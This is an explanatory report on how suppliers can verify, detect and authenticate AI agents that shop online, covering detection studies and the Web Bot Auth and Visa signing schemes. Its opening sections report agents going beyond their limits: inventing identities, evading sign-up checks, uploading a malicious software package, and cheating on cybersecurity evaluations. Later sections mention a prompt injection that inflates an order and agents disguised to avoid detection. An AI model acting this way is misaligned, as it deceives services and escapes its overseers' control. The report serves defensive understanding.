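Experts disagree about how significant the episode is. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, takes the behavior itself very seriously because agents from several developers have chosen unauthorized methods when those looked useful.

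It also matters whether the agent believed the situation was real. AISI has found mixed evidence on this. Anthropic has better evidence from a separate incident, in which a misunderstanding with a testing partner left its models connected to the internet. Mythos 5 got through several sign-up hurdles to obtain a genuine account, according to Anthropic's report as quoted on software developer Willison's blog (2026). It then uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior.

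Anthropic's researchers later edited the record of a run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully explain its behavior. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

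These incidents are evidence more of agents' willingness to invent identities than of their ability to pass identity checks. The invented identities in AISI's exercise were online personas, and AISI does not describe any agent passing a document or face check. A supplier would normally take a false name on a sign-up form as a sign of a dishonest customer. But if agents sometimes invent details to finish a difficult task, the customer may be an honest firm that does not know what its agent wrote.

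### What a useful test would measure

A model recorded as passing an identity check may have cheated. The Decoder reports that AISI found every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, for example by searching online for solutions or probing the evaluation software for answers. A model could also beat a simulated KYC check by exploiting a flaw that exists only in the simulation. Testers should inspect what the model did and what the service finally accepted. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat and colleagues checked the last page of each trial themselves instead of relying on the agent's own account.

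A simulated check may also be too easy. It might accept any plausible image of a license, without a real service's record searches, human review or later monitoring. The detector tests in the previous section only partly make up for this, because they measure how often software catches existing fakes, not whether an agent could make a fake, submit it and answer the follow-up questions. A live test would show this, but it needs the service's consent and close supervision. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring.

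Suppose the bracket supplier allows a team of testers to have agents apply for 100 accounts in the names of invented firms. The testers spend $900 on model use and get these results, which are made up for illustration:

| Result | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Applications | 100 |
| Accepted at sign-up | 30 |
| Accepted, with no human help for the agent | 18 |
| Accepted without human help and still open after 30 days | 3 |

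The testers could truthfully report a success rate of 30%, 18% or 3%. The 30% figure is useful if the supplier is worried about fraudsters who work alongside an agent, since they will help it when it gets stuck. The 18% figure measures what the agent can do alone. The 3% figure matters most if the concern is repeated success without detection. To make that figure meaningful, the testers would have to say what the supplier's staff knew, because employees who expect fake applications will find more of them.

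The cost per account also depends on which accounts are counted. The testers spent $30 per accepted account, but $300 per account that the agent obtained without help and the supplier failed to catch. Liu and colleagues argue that their new CAPTCHAs would make attacks ruinously expensive, and that seems right for GPT-5.2. Its run cost $3,122, and its scores suggest that it solved 8 of 135 puzzles, or about $390 per success. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of its puzzles for $6.50. If that total covers the full set of 519 puzzles, each success cost about 40 cents. Unless a service limits the number of attempts, a cheap model that usually fails can be a bigger threat than an expensive one that fails slightly less often.

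A KYC test should give results for each stage and record exactly how people helped the agent, because that help can be anything from fixing a broken tool to sitting in front of the camera. METR's staff logged each type of intervention, including one case where they repaired a fault in the browsing software and the agent still failed. If a person supplied the face for the selfie, the result shows that the agent can fill in forms and upload files, but not that it can pass a face match or a liveness check.

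Comparing agents with human testers on the same budget would also help. If the humans got 40 of their 100 invented firms accepted, the supplier's main problem would be the check itself, and agents would mostly make existing fraud cheaper. Agents would pose a new threat if the humans got only two accepted.

Later detection is the hardest part to measure because it takes time. In the AISI incident, the unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and the institute noticed it on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. AISI owned the machines and could read full records of what the agents had done, whereas a supplier would see only an account and its orders. A 30-day test might also be too short, because an impostor could pay for small orders for months before placing a large one on credit.

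## Detecting an agent that does not declare itself

A supplier that asks online customers whether they are AI agents won't always get a true answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity were inconsistent about identifying themselves when they filled in surveys, which included a question about which AI models the participant had used. To find undeclared agents, a website has to look at the traces that every visit leaves.

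### What a website can observe

A visitor's network address reveals their internet provider or data center. To open an encrypted connection, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs between programs. Once the page loads, its code can read properties such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. The same code can time typing, scrolling and mouse movement to produce a behavioral fingerprint, which helps to tell one kind of visitor from another.

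Agents that run on their developer's servers often stand out before they interact with the page. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from the same company's infrastructure, and no other tool in the study shared its connection details or screen size. Two other cloud agents connected through household internet lines, so their IP addresses closely resembled those of ordinary customers.

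An agent that works in the customer's own browser is harder to recognize. Claude for Chrome, for example, is a browser extension. If the engineering firm's purchasing manager lets it order the brackets, the supplier sees the following:

| Signal | What the website sees | When the agent runs in the manager's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Internet provider or data center | The firm's office |
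| Connection details | Encryption methods the browser supports | Usually the same as when the manager browses |
| Browser properties | Screen, fonts, processor and settings | Mostly those of the manager's laptop |
| Behavior | Timing of typing, scrolling and mouse movement | The agent's own |

Automation software can still leave traces in browser properties. Fayolle and colleagues found that some agents' browsers returned unusual values when a page checked permissions, such as permission to show notifications. But a website that relies mainly on addresses and device details will often detect a familiar customer on a familiar laptop, which is accurate but doesn't show whether an agent is in control.

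### The FP-Agent experiment

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether behavior could reveal an undeclared agent. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum post. Seven agents completed 1,000 trials each. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two were open-source programs (Browser Use and Skyvern). For comparison, 56 students contributed 546 runs on their own computers. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each record.

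The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features from each run. They trained a classifier to label each run as human or as one of the seven agents, using 80% of the runs for training and the rest for testing.

The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose 120 runs come from Comet, and the classifier labels 100 runs as Comet, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 out of 100, or 0.9, and its recall is 90 out of 120, or 0.75. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.82 here. A perfect classifier scores 1. When there are several classes, researchers often average the F1 scores for each class.

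| Features used | F1, agents only | F1, agents and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behavioral | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The agents behaved very differently from the students. Several agents put whole pieces of text into a field at once, and those that pressed keys did so only a few milliseconds apart. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly. Their pointers moved along continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps.

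Most of the errors behind the browser score of 0.82 came from confusing Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another, because they had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the agents never ran on the students' computers. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a website could tell the purchasing manager from an agent on the manager's laptop. Wang and colleagues warn that a person and an agent could share a fingerprint in practice.

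### The comparison with Cloudflare

The researchers also tested the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. Their own classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's controls fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so that block probably relied on Manus identifying itself, in which case the controls fully blocked no undeclared agents.

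The comparison favored the classifier, which had trained on hundreds of labeled runs from each of these agents. The Cloudflare settings were a free product aimed largely at AI crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk. The result shows that a small business shouldn't expect a free setting to find browser agents, but the test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid detection.

Cloudflare has since added its own behavioral detection system, Precursor, which launched on July 13, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, explain that automation can now look legitimate in short bursts, so a single test at login or checkout, such as a CAPTCHA, misses too much. Precursor instead collects pointer movement, typing rhythm and changes of focus throughout a session and cross-checks them. For instance, keyboard activity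 when no text field is selected would be suspicious. The company says it records the timing of key presses but not the keys themselves, and does not tie the data to user accounts. Its announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell from it how many of the seven agents Precursor would catch.

In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore report that sessions often shift from human to agent and back. They draw on early data from Cloudflare's Precursor system, which made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 customer sites. A purchasing manager might choose the brackets and then let an agent handle the checkout. In the FP-Agent experiment, by contrast, every run had one kind of visitor throughout, so a classifier could give it a single correct label.

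### Why a score near 1 may not last

The FP-Agent scores are based on few people. The human test set was a fifth of 546 runs, or about 109, so even a classifier that made no mistakes on it could still mistake up to about 2.7% of human runs for agents. The uncertainty is greater because some runs came from the same student. Undergraduates are also an unusually uniform group, and the sample may have included few people who type with one finger, navigate by keyboard or use a screen reader.

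The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behavioral features alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. That average does not separate mistaking a person for an agent, which matters a great deal to a supplier, from mistaking one agent for another, which matters much less. Adding browser features raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents' browser fingerprints largely reflected the machines they ran on, so the classifier may partly have recognized the researchers' computers, which would not appear in a real website's traffic.

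Detecting an agent from its behavior also takes time. The behavioral score leveled off after roughly three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. Using both kinds of features shortened this to about one minute. A supplier could still hold an order for review after checkout, but it could not count on recognizing an agent as soon as it arrived.

None of the seven agents was trying to avoid the detector. Wang and colleagues expect detection to get harder as agents imitate people better.

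### What the other 2026 studies add

Fayolle and colleagues tested how well a website could classify visits from technical signals alone, without using behavior. Their data covered 1,383 visits by agents, older automation tools and people. F1 was 0.54 for the network address, 0.42 for connection details, 0.93 for browser properties and 0.99 for everything together. Browser properties did much better than in the FP-Agent experiment, perhaps because the two experiments used different ones. The people and the locally run agents used the same machines, which made them harder to tell apart. However, there were only two such machines, both belonging to the researchers, so the scores could be much lower for a more varied group of customers.

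*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined technical and behavioral signals for six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. Some agents used recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Connection details gave an F1 score of 0.74 out of 1, and request headers, the technical notes that accompany each request, gave 0.79. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked nearly identical on both. Behavior separated all the agents and people perfectly.

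This perfect score may not carry over to a shop. The behavioral features included which pages a visitor had reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs, so the classifier could have used that to tell them from the people who completed it. The participants also used the researchers' laptop, so the technical features may have identified the laptop instead of a human visitor. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the source, the F1 for recognizing people from connection details fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

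Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, looked for the smallest set of features that could detect an agent. Two features, how often the mouse moved and how much click length varied, were enough to catch every agent in their test. A supplier might not need to collect 50 kinds of behavioral data about its customers, which would be good for privacy. But all 1,025 agent sessions used one set-up, Claude controlling Chrome through the automation program Playwright. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, and the researchers generated the ordinary bot sessions artificially.

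The most useful finding is that the signal came from the way Playwright operates a browser, not from the AI model's reasoning. A conventional script that used Playwright might therefore look much the same as an AI agent, and artificial bot data can't show whether the detector would tell them apart. An agent that worked some other way might not produce the signal at all.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assumed that a website already knew its visitor was an agent and tried to identify which of 14 AI models it was running on. Using clicks, scrolling and timing on Wikipedia and Amazon, they reached F1 scores of up to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. A malicious website could use the same method to choose an attack known to work on the visitor's model.

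| Study | What the classifier had to identify | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human or which agent | 7 | 56 students |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Human, which agent or which automation tool | 6 | The researchers, on two machines |
| Kang and colleagues | Human, which agent or which crawler | 6 | 30 participants |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Human, bot or agent | 1 set-up | Recorded CAPTCHA sessions |
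| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Which AI model | 14 models | None |

#### Agents the detector has not seen

New agents appear constantly, so a supplier needs to know how a detector handles one that was missing from its training data. Wang, Fayolle and Kang did not test this. Choudhary and colleagues tested it indirectly, by training four detectors only on humans and ordinary bots and then running them on agents. Three of the detectors classified 30% to 39% of the agents as human, and the fourth classified none as human. Since results varied this much among detectors with the same training data, a buyer can't assume much about a product without testing it on new agents.

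Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier did little better than guessing when the software around a model changed, although training on both kinds of software restored an F1 of 0.74 to 0.81. They also tested whether a classifier could detect unfamiliar models. They measured the chance that it would rate a visit by an unknown model as stranger than a visit by a known one, so guessing scores 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6 and the best reached 0.84, but one scored 0.38. That model was the easiest to identify once the classifier had trained on it.

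#### Agents that act more like people

Attempts to disguise agents have had mixed results. Fayolle and colleagues found that features meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to detect, because they produced combinations of properties that real browsers rarely have. Choudhary and colleagues gave their agent increasingly realistic mouse movements and still detected it every time, but the agent always used Playwright, and they expect that other ways of controlling a computer would require different detection. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that disrupting the agents' timing sharply reduced the classifier's scores until they retrained it on the new behavior.

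*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports a more recent test with less encouraging results for websites. An agent built to act more like a person got through 71 of 80 tasks on protected sites. Detectors seem to do well when they have fresh examples of the agents they face, so large providers that see a lot of traffic and can retrain often may have an advantage. A detector that a supplier built for itself may not work several months later.

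### False alarms among 10,000 sessions

As with document and face checks, many alarms are false when the targets are rare. Suppose 10,000 visitors use the bracket supplier's website in a month and 200 of them are agents. If the detector catches 95% of agents (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of people (its false-positive rate), it flags 190 agents and 98 of the 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors are human.

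F1 also depends on the mix of agents and people. The detector's F1 for the agent class would be 0.78 on the supplier's traffic but 0.97 in a laboratory test with equal numbers of agents and people. Humans produced only 7% of the runs in the FP-Agent data, but people would probably far outnumber browser agents at most suppliers. A supplier comparing products should therefore ask for each product's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then calculate the other measures using its own traffic mix.

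The outcome depends heavily on both the share of agents and the false-positive rate. The detector in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* had a false-positive rate of 2.58% on records from the FP-Agent experiment, and one row below uses that rate. Sensitivity is 95% in every row.

| Agents among 10,000 sessions | False-positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are people |
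|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 200 | 2.58% | 190 | 253 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |

Sensitivity alone can be even more misleading. Choudhary and colleagues found that a classifier using a single feature caught every agent, but only because it labeled every visitor an agent.

False alarms will probably also affect some customers more than others. A customer who pastes text from another document or uses assistive software to fill in forms may resemble an agent on every visit, so repeating the test would not help. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* states that its false-positive rate does not cover mobile browsers, privacy extensions or assistive tools.

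The supplier must also decide what to do when a flag is correct. Suppose ten of its 200 agent visitors work for impostors and the detector catches them at the same rate as the others. Blocking every flagged visitor would stop nine or ten of these agents, but it would also turn away 98 people and about 180 agents sent by genuine customers. For most suppliers, that would do far more harm than good. Asking flagged visitors to confirm an unusual order would do much less damage, and an honest customer could easily comply.

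### Orders sent through an API

When the engineering firm's software orders through an API, the supplier has no typing, scrolling or mouse movement to examine. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) lists what a service can see for each way of connecting to it. A visitor in a browser exposes request headers, behavior and browser properties, but an API client exposes only the headers. Agents and ordinary programs can use the same interface with equally valid credentials.

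Automation is normal on an API, so it isn't evidence of an AI agent. Even across the whole web, Cloudflare attributes roughly 57% of requests to bots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026).

The supplier can also examine how the program opened its connection, but this mostly identifies the software library. The three crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested contained no AI model, yet each had its own consistent pattern across 30 sessions. Fayolle and colleagues tested an agent called OpenClaw that sometimes fetched pages without a browser. When it did, its connection details matched some of those from cURL, a standard download tool with no AI in it. The supplier may be able to tell from a change in this pattern that the firm has switched programs, but not whether the new one is an agent.

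Timing looks more promising, since an agent may pause while its model computes the next step. Using request timing, Kang and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.85 over full sessions, but only about 0.3 after the first few requests. An API order may need only two requests, one for a price and one to confirm. Their agents also used browsers, where loading a page triggers many requests. An ordinary program can pause too, while it waits for a database or a manager's approval. None of these studies tested whether a service could recognize AI agents among real API orders.

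Xu and Li suggest testing for a language model directly. The service sends a short written report with a question about it, which a model can answer easily but a simple script can't. Eight models answered 96.5% of such questions correctly, using an average of about 1,650 tokens (word fragments) per question. This could help a service that wants to admit agents and keep out scripts. It would be much less useful for finding undeclared agents, because an agent could pass for a script by answering wrongly. A script could also use a model to answer the question and then place an order that the model had no part in choosing.

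The supplier can still check the account's records. They show how long the firm has been a customer, what it usually buys, where the goods go and whether it pays. They also show which API key the program used, when the supplier issued that key and which network addresses requests using it normally come from. These records help the supplier detect a stolen key or a mistaken order, whatever kind of software sent the order.

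Suppose the engineering firm has ordered similar brackets every three months for two years, always during office hours and from the same network. One night the supplier receives messages that use the firm's key but come from a new network address. They request prices for 60 combinations of material and quantity within two minutes, then order 40 titanium brackets for delivery to another city. The firm may have started using an AI agent or installed a conventional price-comparison program, or somebody may have stolen the key. The supplier can't tell which from the messages, but it can still hold the order and call the purchasing manager on the number already in its files.

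## Signed requests that show who runs an agent

An agent that declares itself could spare the supplier some of this guesswork, provided that an impostor can't make the same declaration. Web requests usually carry a User-Agent header that names the sending program, but the sender can write anything there, so a thief's program can use the name of a popular shopping agent.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why other common methods are also inadequate. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, so a network address may identify the cloud company instead of the operator. An operator could agree on a password with each website, but that is impractical for an agent that may visit any shop on the web, and the password becomes less secure as more websites hold it.

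A digital signature avoids these problems, because a website can check it with the operator's public key alone.

### What the agent signs

The rules for signing web requests come from RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024. In it, Backman, Richer and Sporny explain that a signature over the raw message would often fail because machines between the sender and the website may legitimately reorder or add headers. The signer therefore chooses which parts of the request to cover and writes them out in a fixed format, producing a text called the signature base.

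Suppose the software company that runs the engineering firm's agent owns the web address agents.example, and the agent orders the forty brackets on the supplier's website, brackets.example. The signature base could look like this, with the long values shortened and the last entry, normally a single line, split up:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": brackets.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:9mK4...=:
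"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
   "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
   ;created=1796137200;expires=1796137500
   ;nonce="k7Qz...";keyid="wT3f...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `@method`, `@authority`, `@path` | The request submits data (POST) to this supplier's order page |
| `content-digest` | A digest of the order itself: forty brackets for $4,200 |
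| `signature-agent` | The web address where the operator publishes its public keys |
| `created`, `expires` | The time limits, in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature dates from 3 p.m. UTC on December 1, 2026, and lasts five minutes |
| `nonce` | A random value that the agent uses only once |
| `keyid` | Which of the operator's keys made the signature |
| `tag` | The scheme the signature belongs to |

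The agent's software signs this text, the signature base, with the secret key. It then sends the order with the signature in one header and the list of covered parts in another. The supplier can rebuild the signature base from the request, so the software doesn't send it.

### How the supplier checks the signature

The supplier first reads the list of covered parts and rejects the request if something important is missing or the time limit has passed. If it enforces one-time values, it also rejects a nonce it has already seen. It then finds the public key that matches the key identifier, rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived, and tests the signature against that text. If someone had redirected the order to a different page in transit, the rebuilt text would differ from the signed text and the test would fail.

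An RFC 9421 signature can't cover the body of a request directly, so the agent signs a digest of the order. If an attacker changed the quantity from 40 to 400 but left the old digest in place, the signature would still pass verification. Backman and colleagues warn that the supplier must also compute the digest of the order it received and compare it with the signed one. They recommend testing the whole system with bad signatures, because a website that has accidentally stopped checking will still accept every good one.

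Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for identifying automated visitors, builds on RFC 9421 but requires an agent to sign very little of the request. The signature must cover the website's name, the address where the operator publishes its keys, the time limits, the key identifier and the tag. Signing the page, the order and the nonce is optional. Meunier and Major acknowledge that anyone who captured a minimal signature could attach it to any other request to the same website until it expired, and they recommend a lifetime of up to 24 hours. They chose a low minimum because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold outgoing data in memory.

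That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but not for a $4,200 order. The supplier should insist on the fuller version in the example. Under the standard, a website can refuse a request and send back a list of the parts it wants signed, along with a nonce it chooses.

### How the supplier finds the key

Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed location on its website, so a supplier can find them without any earlier contact between the two companies. The agent's request names agents.example, so the supplier fetches the file from there over an encrypted connection, picks out the key with the right identifier and keeps a copy for later orders.

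The web address identifies the operator, so the operator can change keys without losing its record with the supplier. It adds the new key to its key file and removes the old one when that key expires. Until the supplier fetches the file, the address in the request is an unverified claim, like the name in a User-Agent header.

A supplier could undo this protection by storing keys without recording where each one came from. An impostor could publish a key at its own address and send one ordinary request so that the supplier stored the key. It could then use that key to sign an order that named agents.example. The supplier would recognize the key, accept the signature and attribute the order to the software company, which would have no way of noticing. Meunier and Major therefore require suppliers to look up the address and the key together.

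Sometimes the supplier can't reach the file, perhaps because the operator's website is down. If the supplier has no stored copy of the key, the request is "unverified", which is different from having an invalid signature. Meunier and Major advise treating an unverified status as one signal among others, since an outage is not evidence of fraud.

Anyone with a web address can publish keys, including a fraudster, so a supplier may rely on an agent registry to learn which operators are worth trusting. A registry can list only the operators' web addresses, in which case the supplier fetches the keys from each operator, or it can hold the keys itself. An operator that hosts its own keys can replace a stolen one faster because it doesn't need the registry's help. If the registry holds the keys, its keeper can cut off an agent by deleting its key, even if the operator objects.

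IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft linked to Web Bot Auth, also proposes a standard "card" on which an operator can state who it is, what its agent is for and how many requests to expect. Operators fill in their own cards, so a supplier would still need someone to vet the operator.

### The state of the standard

RFC 9421 is an established standard, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Meunier (2025) presented the first two documents to the IETF in May 2025. The working group's charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the target for sending finished specifications to the IETF's steering group, but the group did not publish its first official version of the protocol until September 1, 2026. Its two authors work at Cloudflare and Google.

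Developers have started implementing the draft before it is final. Code for making or checking the signatures exists in several programming languages, and there are add-ons for the Apache and Caddy web servers. Early adopters risk falling out of date, because the draft has already changed the format of one header and some agents still send the old one.

The charter covers websites meant for people and excludes APIs, so the group is not designing for an agent that orders brackets through the supplier's API. Nothing in RFC 9421 prevents its use there, however. The software company could register its public key with the supplier when it sets up the connection, then sign each order. Signing would be safer than using an API key, because a signing key never has to leave the operator's systems.

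The group also will not standardize ways to authenticate the person behind an agent, rate an agent's reputation or detect bots that don't take part. This keeps the project manageable but leaves out much of what a supplier wants to know.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Card networks have added some of the missing pieces for shopping. Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, on October 14, 2025. The protocol uses RFC 9421 signatures and adds three kinds of information to an agent's request.

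In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a signed statement of intent shows the merchant that a trusted agent wants to see a product's details or buy it. Consumer-recognition data indicates whether the customer has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before. Finextra's *Deep dive the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* gives a loyalty number and a device identifier as examples of this data. Optional payment data lets the agent support the merchant's preferred form of checkout.

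According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's main task is to rebuild the signature base and check it with the agent's public key. The protocol also provides signatures for recognizing the consumer and for payment. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants, or the companies that handle their web traffic, compare the agent's signature with Visa's registry of approved agents.

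Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare does this for its customers. It confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the key, and checks the time limits and the nonce. It then checks the tag, which is `agent-browser-auth` for an agent that is looking around and `agent-payer-auth` for one that is paying. Only then does it rebuild the signature base and test the signature. (The sample request in the same article has the general `web-bot-auth` tag, which would fail the tag check as they describe it.)

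| | Web Bot Auth | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone with a web address | Agents that Visa has approved |
| Where the public key is | On the operator's website | In a directory that Visa hosts |
| Nonce | Optional | Required |
| Purpose of the visit | Not stated | Browsing or paying |
| Customer data | None | Whether the merchant already knows the customer |
| Payment data | None | Optional |

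The bracket supplier could use the protocol if the engineering firm paid by Visa card. The first version applies only to Visa's network, so it would not cover an order on 30-day terms.

Cloudflare also planned a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a website's other bot defenses. The setting would save a busy shop a lot of work, but anyone who stole a registered agent's key would get past those defenses too.

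#### Adoption in 2026

Payment companies have adopted the idea ahead of evidence that shoppers use it. On November 18, 2026, Visa extended its Agentic Ready program in the Asia-Pacific region to the companies that accept payments, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). The more than 50 initial partners include Adyen, Stripe and several large Japanese card issuers. They are testing agent purchases in live systems, including how to recognize a trusted agent, and Visa expects more partners to join during 2027. Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026) reports a similar expansion in Europe.

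These programs show the industry is preparing, but a list of partners does not indicate how many purchases agents have signed. If large payment processors were still testing how to recognize trusted agents in November, a typical small supplier probably could not do it yet.

Competing schemes are another obstacle. Digital Transactions' *Visa Launches Trusted Agent, an Agentic Commerce Protocol* reports that Mastercard and American Express, like Visa, have chosen Web Bot Auth as a foundation. The basic signature check should therefore be similar for all three, but the directories and additional data may still differ. Thad Peterson of the research firm Datos Insights told the publication that two or three standards would eventually prevail worldwide. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working to make their agent protocols compatible, according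 to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the signature on the bracket order is valid, the supplier knows that someone with a key published at agents.example signed the covered parts of the request, and that nobody has changed them since. The signature identifies only the software company's web address. The supplier can bill the engineering firm because the order came through the firm's account.

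The supplier can tell from a valid signature that whoever controls agents.example vouches for the key, but not which legal entity that is or whether it is the well-known company the name suggests. A fraudster could register a similar domain and produce valid signatures from it. An approved-agent registry helps to the extent that its keeper has vetted the operator.

The signature also does not show that the agent is working properly. If a prompt injection on a supplier's product page made the agent order 400 brackets instead of 40, the agent's software would still sign the order, and every check would pass. The same would happen if the agent misread the drawings.

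*Trusted Agent Protocol*, the documentation that accompanies Visa's sample code, says a signature lets merchants verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act." A signature made with the agent's key can't establish this by itself. At most, it shows that the operator claims to have permission, and the merchant has to trust the operator's records and Visa's vetting. The principal's own signature on a mandate, such as the purchasing manager's $5,000 limit, would be better evidence.

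Web Bot Auth is designed not to identify the person behind an agent. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one human being, because websites could then use it to track that person. They suggest keys that stand for a company or a piece of software. An agent's signatures would therefore look the same even if the purchasing manager responsible for it had left the company months ago.

Some operators rent a remote browser from another company. Both companies can sign the same request, and the supplier can check each signature separately. The signatures show that both companies handled the request, but not that the operator authorized the browser company to act on its behalf.

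### Copied requests

A copy of a signed order is still valid. Encryption protects requests as they cross the internet, but a copy might leak from a log or from a company that handles the supplier's web traffic. With the fuller signature, a thief could not change the order but could resend it, and the supplier might ship and bill for the forty brackets twice.

Together, the time limit and the nonce prevent the supplier from accepting the same signed request twice. The supplier needs to store each nonce only until the signature expires. At ten signed requests a second, it would have to store 3,000 nonces if signatures lasted five minutes, compared with 864,000 if they lasted a day. Its servers must also share a single list, because two servers with separate lists could each accept the same order once.

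Patton (2025) told the IETF that he and Jonathan Hoyland, a colleague at Cloudflare, were concerned that even with these measures, RFC 9421 might not be secure enough for identifying bots. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail.

A supplier with heavy traffic may want to check one signature and then issue a temporary pass for the rest of the visit. The pass works like a password, so anyone who copies it can use it. Meunier and Major advise that the pass last no longer than the original signature and allow nothing the signature didn't cover.

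### Stolen keys

Nonces and short time limits do not stop a thief who has the secret key, because the thief can keep signing new orders. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, the operator can revoke the key only by removing it from its published file. The operator has no way to alert suppliers that have already stored a copy.

In the draft's sample file, suppliers may keep a copy for a day. Suppose the software company discovers that a key has been stolen and removes it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. A supplier that refreshed its copy at 8:59 could go on accepting the thief's orders until 8:59 on Wednesday. A one-hour limit would reduce that period to an hour but could require up to 24 times as many downloads. The thief can also use the key until somebody notices the theft, which may take much longer than a day.

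Suppliers can't safely solve this by dropping a stored key whenever they can't reach the operator's file, because one outage at the software company would cut off its legitimate agents everywhere. A registry that holds keys has a similar delay if companies that check signatures keep their own copies, as Cloudflare does.

Operators can limit the damage by keeping signing keys in protected storage and replacing them regularly, as Backman and colleagues recommend. Using a different key for each agent also lets the operator withdraw one without stopping the others. The supplier's best protection is to keep checking for unusual orders, such as forty titanium brackets for delivery to another city, and to follow up by phone even when the signature is valid.

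### Agents that never sign

Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is human, automated or trying to hide. An unsigned order could come from the purchasing manager, an agent in the manager's browser, or an impostor. A supplier that refused all unsigned orders would turn away nearly all its human customers.

Signing is voluntary and meant for operators that want websites to recognize them. An operator with a bad reputation can stop signing or start again at a new web address. Some honest operators may also object to leaving an identifiable record at every website. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that would let a website admit the bots it wants without tying each request to a specific sender. This could help a news site limit traffic, but it would be of little use to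 a supplier that needs to know who is responsible for an order.

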